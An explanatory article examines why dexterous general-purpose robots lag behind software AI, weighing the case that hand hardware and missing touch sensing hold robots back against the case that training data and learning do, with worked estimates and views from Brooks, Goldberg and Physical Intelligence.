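# Why dexterous general-purpose robots lag behind software AI

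## What dexterity asks of a robot

Dexterity, in robotics, is the ability to move and use varied objects with a hand or gripper precisely, quickly and without damage. For decades, factory robots have needed very little of it. An arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times needs strength and accuracy, but engineers can arrange its surroundings so that almost nothing varies. A general-purpose robot has to do many kinds of handwork in places that nobody arranged for it, so most of its work depends on dexterity. Humanoids, which have a head, two arms and usually legs, get most of the attention, but a pair of arms on a table has the same difficulty handling objects.

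Software AI has meanwhile moved very fast. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Anthropic's AI model Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, and the four machine checks described in Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) found no errors either. Earlier that month Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced models that formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

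Shortly after a humanoid robot ran 100 metres faster than Usain Bolt, Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University pointed out in The Conversation that no robot can yet reliably carry a laundry basket to the machine, sort the clothes, hang them up, fold them and iron them (*Humanoid robots can sprint and box*, 2026). Robots can manage some of these steps. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of robot abilities for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a robot takes about twenty times as long as a person to fold an inside-out T-shirt.

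### From the camera to the fingertip

Picking up a mug by its handle is a much easier job than laundry, and it already uses every part of the machine.

The robot first has to sense the mug. Cameras on its head or wrists record the mug, and software estimates where the handle is, perhaps to within a few millimetres. The estimate tends to get worse as the fingers close, when it matters most, because they hide the handle from view. Sensors in the joints measure how far each finger has bent. Some hands also have tactile sensors, which measure contact on the robot's surface, such as pressure, sideways force or slip. The MIDAS hand, a university design, has 283 tactile sensing points, called taxels, according to the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026). A human hand has roughly 17,000 touch receptors. Many robots have no touch sensors and work from the cameras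 alone.

The readings go to the policy, the learned program that turns them into movement commands. For general-purpose robots, the policy is now often a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that takes camera images and an instruction ("pick up the mug") and outputs robot movements. Much of its training data comes from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Benjie Holson, who devised a well-known set of household challenges for robots, describes how a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times and a model then learns from the recordings.

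Most developers first train a general model on many tasks, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small amount of data for one task or robot. When the company Physical Intelligence tried Holson's challenges, most took under nine hours of new data each. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52% for the fine-tuned models. The company also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model that had no earlier training on robot data, and it completed none of the tasks.

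Data recorded on one body transfers poorly to a robot with a different body, because the two differ in shape, sensing, strength and timing. Roboticists call these differences the embodiment gap. A mug-lifting skill from a two-fingered arm with an overhead camera can't be copied directly to a five-fingered humanoid that has to shift its hips to keep its balance as it reaches.

Inference, which means running a trained model to get an output, takes a noticeable time with a large network. So a VLA usually outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements, which the robot carries out while the network computes the next one. This adds latency, the delay between sensing something and acting on it. If a mug begins to slip just after a chunk has started, images of the slip may not affect the fingers until the next chunk, and a mug in free fall drops about 20 centimetres in a fifth of a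 second.

A low-level controller operates below the policy. It is a far simpler program and commonly runs hundreds of times a second or more. The simplest kind compares each joint's measured angle with its target and drives the motor in proportion to the difference. Pei describes newer systems that add a "contact layer" at this level, which can use touch or force readings to correct the grip without waiting for the large network.

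A robot finger also needs an actuator, the device that produces motion, usually an electric motor with its gears or tendons. Small motors spin fast and push weakly, but a finger needs to move more slowly and push harder. Without friction, a 50:1 gearbox would multiply the turning force by fifty and divide the speed by fifty. Real gearboxes have friction, which resists force travelling backwards from the finger to the motor. Backdrivability is how easily an outside force can move a joint back through its gears. A finger that bumps the mug gives way if its backdrivability is good. Otherwise it shoves the mug across the table, and the motor current may show hardly any sign of the collision.

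Designers can also put the motors in the forearm and pull the fingers with tendons, roughly as the human body does. That keeps the hand light, but the tendons rub, stretch and go slack, so the same turn of the motor doesn't always bend the finger by the same amount, and someone has to keep recalibrating. Rigid linkages are stronger and cheaper, but they usually tie several joints together, so the joints can't move separately.

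This is why engineers count degrees of freedom (DoF), each of which is one independent way a joint can move. In *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, Newman (2026) counts roughly two dozen in the human hand. In robot hands, only the "active" DoF have their own motor. One widely used linkage hand has 12 DoF in total, of which 6 are active. Pei notes that vendors mix the two counts, so advertised figures should be compared with care. The most advanced commercial hands now have about 20 to 22 active DoF.

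At the other extreme is the gripper, a simple robot hand, usually with two parallel fingers that open and close. A gripper can lift a mug well but has trouble with a dress shirt or an orange. The gripper on Physical Intelligence's robot was too wide to fit into the shirt's sleeve, and the robot could peel an orange only after the company gave it a tool.

### The trouble with contact

A small error has little effect while the hand is still moving through free air, but it can have a large one once the fingertip touches the mug.

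The force on a fingertip is zero until it touches, and a fraction of a millimetre later it can be several newtons (one newton is about the weight of a small apple). Stiffness is the measure of how steep that rise is. A controller that pushes harder the further a finger is from its target makes the finger behave like a spring, for which

force = stiffness × displacement.

If a fingertip has a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre and a camera error puts its target position 2 millimetres inside the wall of the mug, the finger presses with 5,000 × 0.002 = 10 newtons. If the error is in the other direction, the finger stops short of the mug and applies no force. Ten newtons won't break a ceramic mug, but it might crush a paper cup full of coffee.

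A softer finger applies less force but is easier to push out of place. At a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, the same 2 millimetres produce only 1 newton, but a sideways load of 4 newtons, about the weight of a mug, moves the fingertip 8 millimetres, which is too far for putting a key in a lock. People stiffen and relax their fingers from moment to moment. A robot can do this too, if its actuators allow it and its policy or controller sets the right stiffness at the right time.

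A second jump occurs when the object slips. Friction can hold an object only up to a limit, which is roughly the squeezing force times a fixed number called the coefficient of friction. Suppose two fingers pinch a 4-newton mug from either side. If the coefficient is 0.5, each finger must press with at least 4 newtons, because the two fingers then provide up to 2 × 0.5 × 4 = 4 newtons of friction. If the mug is wet and the coefficient falls to 0.2, each finger must press with at least 10 newtons. A camera image of the mug may look much the same in both cases. If the fingers press with slightly less than the required force, the mug starts to slide and they have to handle a moving object.

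A program that plans or simulates a grasp on a mug has to track the contact at each fingertip. Each one can be off the mug, holding it or sliding along it, and every combination has its own equations of motion. Five fingertips make 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and the hand may pass through several of them in a second. Deformable objects are harder still, because handling them changes their shape, as when lifting one corner of a T-shirt moves the rest of it.

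A robot that only has to cross a room has none of these problems. It can be 10 centimetres off its path and still arrive, and Rivière and Denain give this as one reason why delivery and inspection robots are already in commercial use while most handwork remains in the laboratory. Within handwork, too, robots do better at less precise tasks. In *HandsOn* (2026), a benchmark of simulated tasks for robot hands, the tested policies succeeded in 35–51% of attempts at pushing things, moving hinged objects, and picking things up and putting them down. They succeeded in only 2–3% of attempts at tool use and precise fitting, although human operators had demonstrated all of those tasks in the same simulation. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, uses the phrase "last few millimetres" to mean that AI models still handle physical contact poorly, and expects a solution within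 one to three years, according to 古月 (2026), in *机器人开始“上班”了，但“顶班”还差最后几毫米*, an article on the Chinese business site Caijing.

### Moravec's paradox

In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers fairly easily reach an adult's level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it is "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. This contrast is known as Moravec's paradox. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalls that researchers at MIT and Stanford connected their reasoning programs to cameras and robot arms in the early 1970s. The programs could reason roughly as well as college freshmen, but they took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and sometimes failed.

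The usual explanation is evolutionary. Animals have had to see and move to survive for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become very good at it. Abstract reasoning may be less than a hundred thousand years old, and people are bad at it, which makes it look harder than it is. Because everyone has the older skills, nobody notices how much they involve. Physical Intelligence adds that people can't put these skills into words, so the web text that language models learn from contains very little about them.

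*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (Narayanan, 2026) disputes this, objecting that no one has tested the paradox. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as judging how bright an image is, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. AI researchers leave out both groups because they find them uninteresting, so the remaining tasks are bound to be easy for one and hard for the other, which is the paradoxical pattern. Computer vision was a standard example of a skill that would be hard for machines until deep learning transformed it around 2012.

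The objection seems right about prediction. Knowing that a task is easy for people isn't enough to predict how long it will stay unsolved for robots. Moravec named two skills, perception and mobility, and perception has since improved enormously, while robots can now sprint. The paradox now applies largely to handwork. The evolutionary explanation is also too general to help an engineer, since it would be consistent with robots lacking almost anything. Moravec himself suggested that they lacked computing power. In 1991 he estimated that emulating a whole brain would take ten trillion arithmetic operations per second. Ordinary graphics cards passed that figure years ago, so either his estimate was too low or robots lacked something else as well.

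### Four meanings of "lagging"

People who say robots lag can mean at least four different things, and a robot may do well on one but badly on another.

One is the range of tasks, meaning how many different objects, places and jobs the robot can handle without new training. Wang's standard for a breakthrough is a robot that completes about 80% of tasks in about 80% of unfamiliar settings, following spoken or written instructions. Most published demonstrations provide little evidence of range, because they show a robot that its makers fine-tuned for one task in one setting.

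A robot's success rate, the share of its attempts that succeed, is easy to overestimate. A video may show the one good attempt out of a hundred, as Newman warns. Success rates also tend to fall as tasks get longer. If each movement succeeds 99% of the time, failures are independent, and the robot can't recover from them, it will complete ten movements in a row about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90) and fifty in a row only about 61% of the time. A robot that notices a dropped sleeve and picks it up again can do much better.

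Speed usually means a robot's time per task compared with a person's. Rivière and Denain say robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. They don't regard this as the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day, or fold the washing while its owner is out.

A dexterous robot also needs hardware that doesn't break or wear out quickly, which is hardly a concern with software. 古月 cites industry insiders who say that advanced hands with touch sensors survive only weeks, or two to three months, of continuous factory work.

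A robot can do much better on one of these measures than on another. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that a French laundry robot from the start-up Gobano Robotics, which folded only white towels, worked an 18-hour shift with 99.5% success, by the company's figures, at 68% of a human worker's output.

Explanations for the lag mostly involve four possible causes: hands that are too weak or fragile, a missing sense of touch, too little data on physical interaction, and models too large or slow to run on the robot.

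## The case that the body holds robots back

Many roboticists think that two problems with the robot's body, weak hands and missing touch, account for most of the lag. If they are right, a better model can't help much, because the hand can't carry out the model's commands and the sensors miss most of what happens at the fingertips.

The best-known member of this camp is Rodney Brooks, who once led MIT's computer science and AI laboratory and helped create the Roomba robot vacuum. He began building humanoids in 1992, and his company Rethink Robotics later sold thousands of legless humanoids to factories and laboratories. In September 2025 he argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the humanoid companies were training their robots on the wrong data. He has a stake in the dispute because his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked him why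 it bothers when humanoids are about to take over.

### Why video may be the wrong data

Over the past twenty years, neural networks have learned to transcribe speech, label images and write fluent text, largely because engineers stopped hand-coding rules and gave the networks huge numbers of examples. The humanoid companies hope that enough examples of people using their hands will produce dexterity in the same way. Brooks admits that the earlier successes surprised him, but he denies that the networks learned everything from raw data. Each had a front end that processed the signal before the main learning started, and each front end already reflected how people hear, see or write.

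A speech recognizer usually learns from processed sound rather than the raw output of a microphone. A typical system boosts the high frequencies, which matter for consonants, then cuts the sound into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds and measures the strength of each frequency band in each frame. Much of this processing comes from telephone engineers, who wanted to fit more calls onto a wire and worked out how much of a voice they could remove before listeners stopped understanding it. The sound that remained was also enough for neural networks to recognize speech.

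For images, the front end was the convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in a picture, so it doesn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in the lower left corner and at the top. Kunihiko Fukushima based an early version on studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Language models first split text into tokens, which are common words and parts of words. English needs about 50,000 of them. The model then turns each token into a long list of numbers (12,288 in GPT-3), so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. Writing is also a human technology for storing language and sending it elsewhere.

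Nobody can record the feel of a button going through a buttonhole and play it back, as people do with a voice. Brooks thinks engineers don't yet understand what such a recording would have to contain. The skin has several kinds of receptor, and muscles and tendons also sense stretch and force. To show how much people depend on these senses, he cites fifty years of research, including a film of a woman struggling to light a match after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips.

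Figure announced that it would teach its humanoids new skills from first-person video of people, and Tesla had reportedly begun filming workers with five-camera rigs as they folded T-shirts and picked things up. Such videos show where the fingers go but reveal little about how hard they press. A light grip on a dry mug would look much the same on film as the much firmer grip needed for a wet one.

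Teleoperation gives somewhat better data because the robot's own hand performs the task. But Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks, points out that the operators get no force feedback at the wrist and no sense of touch, and can do little with the fingers beyond opening and closing them. Judging from videos, Holson guesses that robots trained this way are precise to about 1–3 centimetres, which is enough for folding towels.

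Brooks also thinks the companies are trying to learn the wrong thing. The kind of policy he criticizes takes current sensor readings and returns the next action. People sometimes seem to follow a plan instead, and use touch to adjust how they carry it out. Someone buttoning a shirt in the dark finds the button, finds the hole, pushes the button through and pulls it from the other side, feeling when to go on to the next step. A robot that worked this way would have to learn both the steps and how touch should change them. Brooks gives much less evidence for this than for his claim about data, mostly personal experience and some of the papers on human touch. Even so, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), he is confident that both claims will hold for at least the next ten years. He is less sure that learning may be the wrong approach altogether, which he also suggests.

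### More than ten years

Brooks concludes that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. He bases the figure on one of his three "laws" of robotics, a rule of thumb that a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after the first laboratory demonstrations before it is cheap and works 99.9% of the time. That level of reliability matters in practice because a robot that packs 1,000 items a day gets 50 of them wrong if it succeeds 95% of the time, but only one if it succeeds 99.9% of the time.

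Brooks thinks no laboratory has come close to demonstrating real dexterity, so the ten years haven't started. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he adds that a new research idea typically takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid demonstration. Working products also spread slowly, and hardware spreads more slowly than software. In 1987 Brooks attended a talk about a car that drove itself on a motorway near Munich. Nearly forty years later, in August 2026, the market leader, Waymo, had a licence for about 4,000 cars in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's traffic. When a reader suggested that AI was shortening these cycles, Brooks replied that people had believed the same about every earlier technology on his list.

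Brooks doesn't expect robots to get cheaper the way computers did. Chipmakers could keep shrinking transistors because a smaller transistor can still represent a one or a zero, but a robot arm has to lift the same box however clever its design. Brooks guesses, in a remark quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), that today's machines may be about four times as large as they need to be, which might eventually allow prices to fall to a quarter of what they are now. Chips made a fourfold gain in about four years at the traditional pace of Moore's law, a doubling roughly every two years.

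Brooks's track record gives his rule of thumb some weight. He has scored his own technology forecasts every January since 2018, and he finds that they have held up well but were slightly too optimistic overall. That is a good record for someone many people considered a pessimist, even allowing for the fact that he scores himself. But he also says that he expected something big and had no idea it would be large language models. A similar surprise in robotics could upset his forecast.

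### Something always has to give

People who build robot hands have reached a similar conclusion without any theory of learning. Alberto Rodriguez, the director of robot behavior at Boston Dynamics, told IEEE Spectrum in October 2026 that "hands are a ruthless design trade-off" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control*). He says that every design gives up something, and that many current ones give up reliability and ease of manufacture. The magazine is harsher, and considers hands that pack everything into a human shape either very fragile or very expensive, and probably both, so they are useful for now only in research and demonstrations.

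Most of the difficulty comes from lack of space. A hand has to be about human size to use human tools, but motors that are strong enough tend to be large. They make the hand bulky if they sit inside it, and putting them in the forearm means running tendons to the fingers, an arrangement that *The Future of Robotics Is in Good Hands* describes as complex, expensive and fragile. Each extra motorized joint leaves less room for the others. Touch sensors and their wiring need room too, and they are most useful at the fingertips, where the hand gets hit most.

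A factory robot's hand also has to survive accidents. Boston Dynamics' *Ask a Roboticist Meet Karl* explains that the hand on the company's Atlas humanoid must lift heavy objects and not break if the robot bangs it on a table or falls over. A delicate hand that works well in a laboratory may not last long in a factory.

Erik Nieves, the head of Plus One Robotics, says in Axios' *Why a humanoid robot isn't ready to take your job*, from January 2026, that the tiny motors needed for human-like motion and precision "don't exist today". People have muscles in the forearm and only tendons in the hand, whereas a robot would need a small motor in every knuckle to match them. Nieves compares the result to tying a shoelace in an oven mitt. Elon Musk, who has a commercial reason to play the problem down, told Tesla's investors that the hand and forearm of its Optimus robot were "an incredibly difficult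 engineering challenge".

Impressive announcements about robot hands can be true but misleading, because a hand that excels in one respect may fall short in others. Newman notes that some robot hands have as many as 27 degrees of freedom, slightly more than a human hand, and that some companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into one fingertip. But no company has made such tiny sensors tough enough for heavy use, and no robot hand comes close to a human hand's combination of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability.

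The robotics researcher Chris Paxton publicly disagreed with Brooks's essay, but he agrees in *Robot Hands Are Getting Better* that a truly general-purpose robot needs much better hands than exist today, for example to use tools and to hold long or thin objects securely.

The trade-off argument shows that designers can't have everything, but a robot may not need everything. In October 2025 Rodriguez told Popular Science, for *Robot hands are becoming more human*, that Atlas could grasp "almost anything that we throw at it", and its hand then had only three fingers, counting the thumb. The newer hand has four, with no little finger, which the designers left out for simplicity and reliability, according to Губайловский in *Компания Boston Dynamics показала новую конструкцию руки робота-гуманоида*. Being able to grasp an object doesn't mean a robot can use it, so this doesn't settle whether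 robots need more humanlike hands. Still, Rodriguez's remarks better support the claim that human hands are hard to copy than the claim that robots can't do much without them. Nieves is also careful to say that motors are what's missing "apart from all the software".

### Did the front ends have to be there?

Brooks's historical argument rests on three successes, all of which had front ends that suited human senses. Engineers would have used such front ends whether they were necessary or only saved time and money, so the three successes don't show which is true. To find out, someone has to leave the front end out and see what happens.

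In image recognition, researchers have more or less replaced built-in structure with data. Vision transformers, a type of network introduced in 2020, have no convolutional layers, which engineers had modelled on the visual cortex. They cut the picture into square patches and learn almost everything else. They did slightly worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, and better when trained on hundreds of millions. This suggests that convolutional layers helped when there was less data, but that enough data could replace them.

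This does only limited damage to Brooks's argument. If a front end matters most when data is scarce, it should matter a great deal in robotics, which has far less data than image recognition did. His argument also combines two claims, one about processing the signal and one about recording it at all. A vision transformer doesn't need the front-end processing, but it still learns from recorded images. A robot that learns about touch from video lacks the recorded signal, like a speech recognizer that learns from silent films. Lip movements carry some information about what people are saying, and the way a sponge deforms carries some information about how hard someone is squeezing it. How much video can reveal about touch is an open question that can't be settled from the history of speech and image recognition.

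Language models are the most awkward of the three cases for Brooks. He acknowledges that many researchers expected machines to need some experience of the things words refer to before they could master language, and that the models mastered it without that experience. A reader of his essay asked whether enough video might make up for missing touch in the same way, then offered one answer, which was that the internet already held the text but has no comparable store of data on dexterity. Language models also produce the same kind of material they learned from, whereas a robot that learns from video has to produce forces, which video doesn't contain.

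### Do robots need touch because people do?

Brooks pointed out that most people can reach into a bag without looking, recognize several objects by feel and pull out the right one. A robot with only cameras on its head can't do that, however well it has learned. He was replying to a reader who mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Her case raises the possibility that people rely on touch simply because they have it, but Brooks said that her hand movements look very different from other people's and that she couldn't do the factory and nursing jobs that humanoid companies have in mind.

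A researcher who signed only as Oliver objected to the match film. He argued that although the woman had used touch all her life, she took only about 20 seconds to find a way of managing without it. He expected that with more practice she would have become about as good as before. His own group has built a soft robot hand that can manipulate objects for long periods without sensors, because its material yields and adapts to the object it is holding. He still thinks dexterity will eventually need sensing, and he agrees with Brooks about humanoids.

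Oliver's hand is evidence against the importance of touch, but its improvement came from better materials and not a better model, so it hardly counts against the importance of the body. Brooks makes a similar point about suction grippers, which have improved a lot in recent years while hands with jointed fingers have progressed very slowly. A suction cup bends to fit the package, so the robot needs hardly any feedback, and developers might be able to train it on video alone.

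Another reader proposed other sensors, such as infrared, ultrasound and accelerometers. Brooks had no objection, and said he was arguing against the plan to use only ordinary cameras. This makes his claim easier to defend, but companies can easily answer it by adding sensors. Figure has already started to do so, and Popular Science reported a month after the essay that the company's new robot had touch sensors in its fingertips. Brooks himself praises an MIT device, which is a crude start at recording touch. A robot hand, fixed about 10 centimetres from the wearer's own, copies the wearer's finger movements and records the readings from its touch sensors. The wearer feels some of the resistance at the joints.

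Brooks's contrast between policies and plans also needs some adjustment. Many current policies output an action chunk, which is a very short plan. But the robot often carries out the chunk without using touch to correct it along the way, and Brooks cares most about that correction.

### What would prove the camp wrong

In 2018 Brooks predicted that dexterous robot hands would become generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hoped, by 2040. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* still listed this prediction as open in July 2026. If a company starts selling such a hand widely in 2028, he will have been too pessimistic.

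Brooks's newer forecast is harder to test than the one in his original essay, which rules out even minimally dexterous humanoids that make a profit before the autumn of 2035. He now writes that deployable dexterity "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", but also that it may improve markedly before then. Robots with such hands could still do plenty of paid work. Pras Velagapudi, the chief technology officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, made this objection in a Deccan Herald profile of Brooks, saying that general-purpose robots don't need human-level dexterity to be valuable.

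Evidence on the argument about data could come sooner. A robot trained only on ordinary video would refute that argument if it could find the right object in a bag by feel or sort several small objects within one hand. Brooks noted in January 2026 that the humanoid companies had shown no videos of either skill.

The claim that the hand is the main limit can be tested now. If it is true, a person operating the hand remotely should fail at roughly the same tasks as the robot does on its own, and a better model should add little while the hand stays the same. Brooks cited Holson's household challenges to show how far robots had to go. Physical Intelligence's results on those challenges three months later already count somewhat against him, because the company achieved them with simple grippers and more training.

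## The case that data and learning hold robots back

Other roboticists think today's robot hands could do far more if robots had the skill to use them. Robots have had very little practice, whereas language models had trillions of words to learn from. These roboticists disagree about how to give robots that skill. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley, wants engineers to build robots that do one job well enough to sell, then record them at work. Physical Intelligence, the company that took on Holson's household challenges, wants to train one general model for all robots and all jobs.

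### A hundred thousand years of reading

Goldberg (2025) estimated the shortage of robot training data in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, an editorial in *Science Robotics*. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all the data used to train a large vision-language model, while the largest robot dataset reported by August 2025 held about one year of recordings.

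Goldberg credits the idea to Kevin Black, a researcher at Physical Intelligence, and gives his reading speed of 238 words a minute in The Investor's Podcast's *The Real Robotics Timeline w/ Ken Goldberg* (2025). The calculation is

years = words of text ÷ words read per year.

Someone who reads 238 words a minute, day and night, gets through about 125 million words a year (238 × 60 × 24 × 365), or 12.5 trillion words in 100,000 years. That is roughly the amount of text used to train a large language model. *Five Orders of Magnitude on Purpose* (2026) takes 15 trillion tokens as a typical size for the training text, which at 1.3 tokens per word is 11.5 trillion words, or 92,000 years of reading.

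Other reasonable assumptions give quite different answers. Someone reading only eight hours a day would need 300,000 years. *The Scale of Robot Training* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2026) estimates 20,000 years, mostly because it assumes a much smaller body of text.

From this ratio, Goldberg forecasts that at current rates of collection, a general-purpose robot with as much data as ChatGPT will be ready in 100,000 years. He told the podcast that he was "sort of exaggerating to make a point". But the rate won't stay the same. If robots recorded one year of data this year and the annual amount doubled every year after that, the total would pass 100,000 years in 17 years. If the annual amount grew tenfold every year instead, it would take six years.

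Robot data costs far more to collect than web text, which people wrote for their own reasons and which can be copied for almost nothing. Collecting robot data takes a robot and usually an operator, and every eight hours of teleoperation yields only eight hours of data, as Goldberg says in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025). At that rate, a hundred thousand years of data would take about 877 million hours, a year's work for some 440,000 full-time operators. At $20 an hour, their wages would come to about $17.5 billion, which is a huge sum for robotics but less than AI companies spend on data centres.

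Cost may not be the only reason nobody has bought the data robots need. In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, why the company didn't hire a hundred times as many operators at once. Levine said that more of the same data would teach the robot more tasks, but that the company didn't yet fully know which data would make it faster, more robust or better at handling unusual cases.

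### Is an hour of reading worth an hour of movement?

Goldberg treats an hour of recorded robot movement as equal to an hour of reading, in which a person takes in about 14,300 words, or 18,600 tokens. A robot's cameras produce far more raw data than that in an hour, but each frame is nearly the same as the one before, and nobody knows how much of the data is useful for learning.

The robotics researcher Chris Paxton made a guess in It Can Think's *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*. He assumed ten frames a second and one useful token per frame, then cut the result by a factor of ten because no robot collects useful data every second of the day. He also noted that each image really takes up at least hundreds of tokens. The result depends enormously on which of these one counts (the last row assumes 200 tokens per image):

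| What counts as data | Tokens per hour of robot time | Robot-years equal to 100,000 years of reading |
|---|---|---|
| One token per frame, a tenth of the time | 3,600 | about 520,000 |
| One token per frame, all the time | 36,000 | about 52,000 |
| The whole image | 7.2 million | about 260 |

Paxton uses the most pessimistic of these counts but aims for only 2 trillion tokens, the amount used to train Meta's older model Llama 2, and gets about 70,000 robot-years. He then divides by 1,000 for the number of robots, by ten for the help that simulation might give, and by ten again for videos of people. That leaves 0.7 years, at a cost of perhaps a billion dollars. Collecting 15 trillion tokens would take about five years.

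The two divisions by ten are the weak part of Paxton's estimate. He based them loosely on experiments that mixed robot data with simulated or human data, but the proportions in a mixture don't show how much of one kind of data can replace another. He acknowledges that the savings may not multiply, and that the hard part may turn out to be the contact between gripper and object, which would require more data from robots themselves. A reader raised the embodiment gap again by asking whether every type of robot might need its own 2 trillion tokens.

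Levine also thinks that counting tokens is misleading, because successive moments of robot data are so alike. He prefers to compare robot data with the datasets used to train models that handle both images and text. He told Patel that when Physical Intelligence last made that comparison, the datasets differed in size by a factor of 10 to 100. Nobody knows how much data a general-purpose robot needs, so nobody can tell from this comparison how far there is to go.

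A robot can also use knowledge that doesn't come from its own data. A VLA starts from a model that has learned from the web to recognize a mug and roughly locate it in a picture. The model can also guess what might happen to someone who walks past a "slippery floor" sign. Levine considers this prior knowledge recent AI's main benefit to robotics. But it includes very little about how to move, and without earlier robot training it wasn't enough for any of Holson's challenges.

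Web data therefore covers some of the 100,000 years, but much of what the robot still needs was never on the web. Goldberg suspects his figure is too low because he expects physical skills to take much more data than language. The figure is good evidence that robots have had very little practice, but it can't show when they will have had enough.

### Useful robots first

Goldberg shares Rodney Brooks's doubts about the humanoid companies' timetables and agrees that no robot can feel a shoelace starting to slip from its fingers. But he thinks the main problem is controlling robot hands rather than building them. Chinese companies, he told The Investor's Podcast, make about a hundred different ones. He expects simple grippers to achieve more than humanlike hands. For many years surgeons sewed up wounds using remotely operated robots with simple grippers and no sense of touch, judging the forces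 by watching the tissue deform.

Goldberg doesn't think simulation or web video can supply the missing data for dexterous tasks any time soon, because neither captures contact accurately enough. That data would have to come from robots at work, but general-purpose robots don't exist yet, and a welding robot's data is too repetitive to be much use. He proposes starting with jobs in which the objects vary a lot but the task and the surroundings stay the same, then moving on to related skills. The income from those jobs would pay for collecting the data.

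To make such a robot reliable enough to sell, Goldberg would combine learning with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering". For example, a motion planner calculates a path for the arm that avoids obstacles, and a Kalman filter combines noisy sensor readings into a better estimate. Engineers can test each part separately and replace it when a better one comes along. Goldberg thinks learning will eventually overtake these methods, but he wants to use them now because he doubts investors and the public will wait very long.

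His example is Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded that makes parcel-sorting machines. It grew out of Dex-Net, a system that his Berkeley group trained on 6 million computer-generated grasps of 10,000 object models. In the laboratory, Dex-Net could pick almost anything out of a bin, including visitors' car keys. In warehouses, the company found that many parcels are loose bags, which the group had hardly tested. If a suction cup lands on a fold, the fold opens as the bag rises, the cup loses its seal and the bag drops. The engineers had to adapt the system using data from real bags.

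Ambi now records every pick, including how long it took and whether the machine dropped the parcel. *Igniting the Real Robot Revolution Requires Closing the “Data Gap”* (Goldberg, 2025), the abstract of a talk at MIT, reports a total of 200,000 hours of robot data and 100 million parcels. That is about seven seconds per parcel, which seems plausible, and about 22 years of data, far more than the one-year dataset in Goldberg's editorial. The company has used the data to improve the sorters and to develop a second machine that stacks boxes.

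These results show that a robot's work can pay for collecting its data. They are much weaker evidence that the method leads to general dexterity. Ambi took four years to collect its 22 years of data, the equivalent of five or six machines running without a break. At that pace, collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 18,000 years. The machines also use suction cups, so however many parcels they sort, the data won't include a finger pushing a button through a buttonhole. Stacking boxes is a real step beyond sorting parcels, but it's still warehouse work with packages. Goldberg limits his own claim for the data to "a practical subclass of robot skills".

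### Intelligence as the bottleneck

Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, says in Sequoia Capital's late 2025 podcast *Training General Robots for Any Task* that robotics has "been always bottlenecked on intelligence". More than ten years ago, he says, robots could clean a whole house if a person teleoperated them, and even simple grippers could have chopped vegetables or cooked. The robot's body was the same whether a person or a program controlled it, so the missing part must have been intelligence.

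Hausman accepts that hands have improved a great deal and that better ones may let robots do more. But a human operator can still do more with simple robot hardware than the robot's software can, so a better hand would mostly add abilities that the software can't use. Levine similarly told Patel that current AI systems "are not pushing the hardware to the limit".

The argument is good for any task that an operator can do through the robot. It doesn't show that the same hardware could do every household task, or work at a useful speed for years without breaking. Operators also have a lifetime of experience with touch, which may help them guess from a camera image how hard the gripper is pressing. A robot without that experience might need a touch sensor to learn to judge this.

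Cheaper hardware has certainly helped researchers who hold this view. In 2014 Levine worked with a research robot that cost $400,000, and the arms at Physical Intelligence now cost about $3,000 each. Camera feedback lets the robot correct small errors, so its arms don't have to be as precise as a factory robot's. Lower prices mean more robots and therefore more data. In It Can Think's *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, Paxton also traces the current boom largely to two research projects that made data cheap to collect. One of them, ALOHA, led to a kit with four arms for about what a single laboratory arm used to cost.

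Hausman argues for a general model from the history of the field. Engineers first tried to write rules for everything a robot might meet, but the world was too complex. They then split the problem into perception, planning and control and trained a separate program for each. This worked better, but the connections between the programs failed. Passing on only an object's position may be enough for a box, but it leaves out most of what matters about a crumpled T-shirt. A single network that turns camera images into motor commands avoids this problem, but it needs a lot of data and lacks common sense. Developers therefore now start with a model that has already learned from the web.

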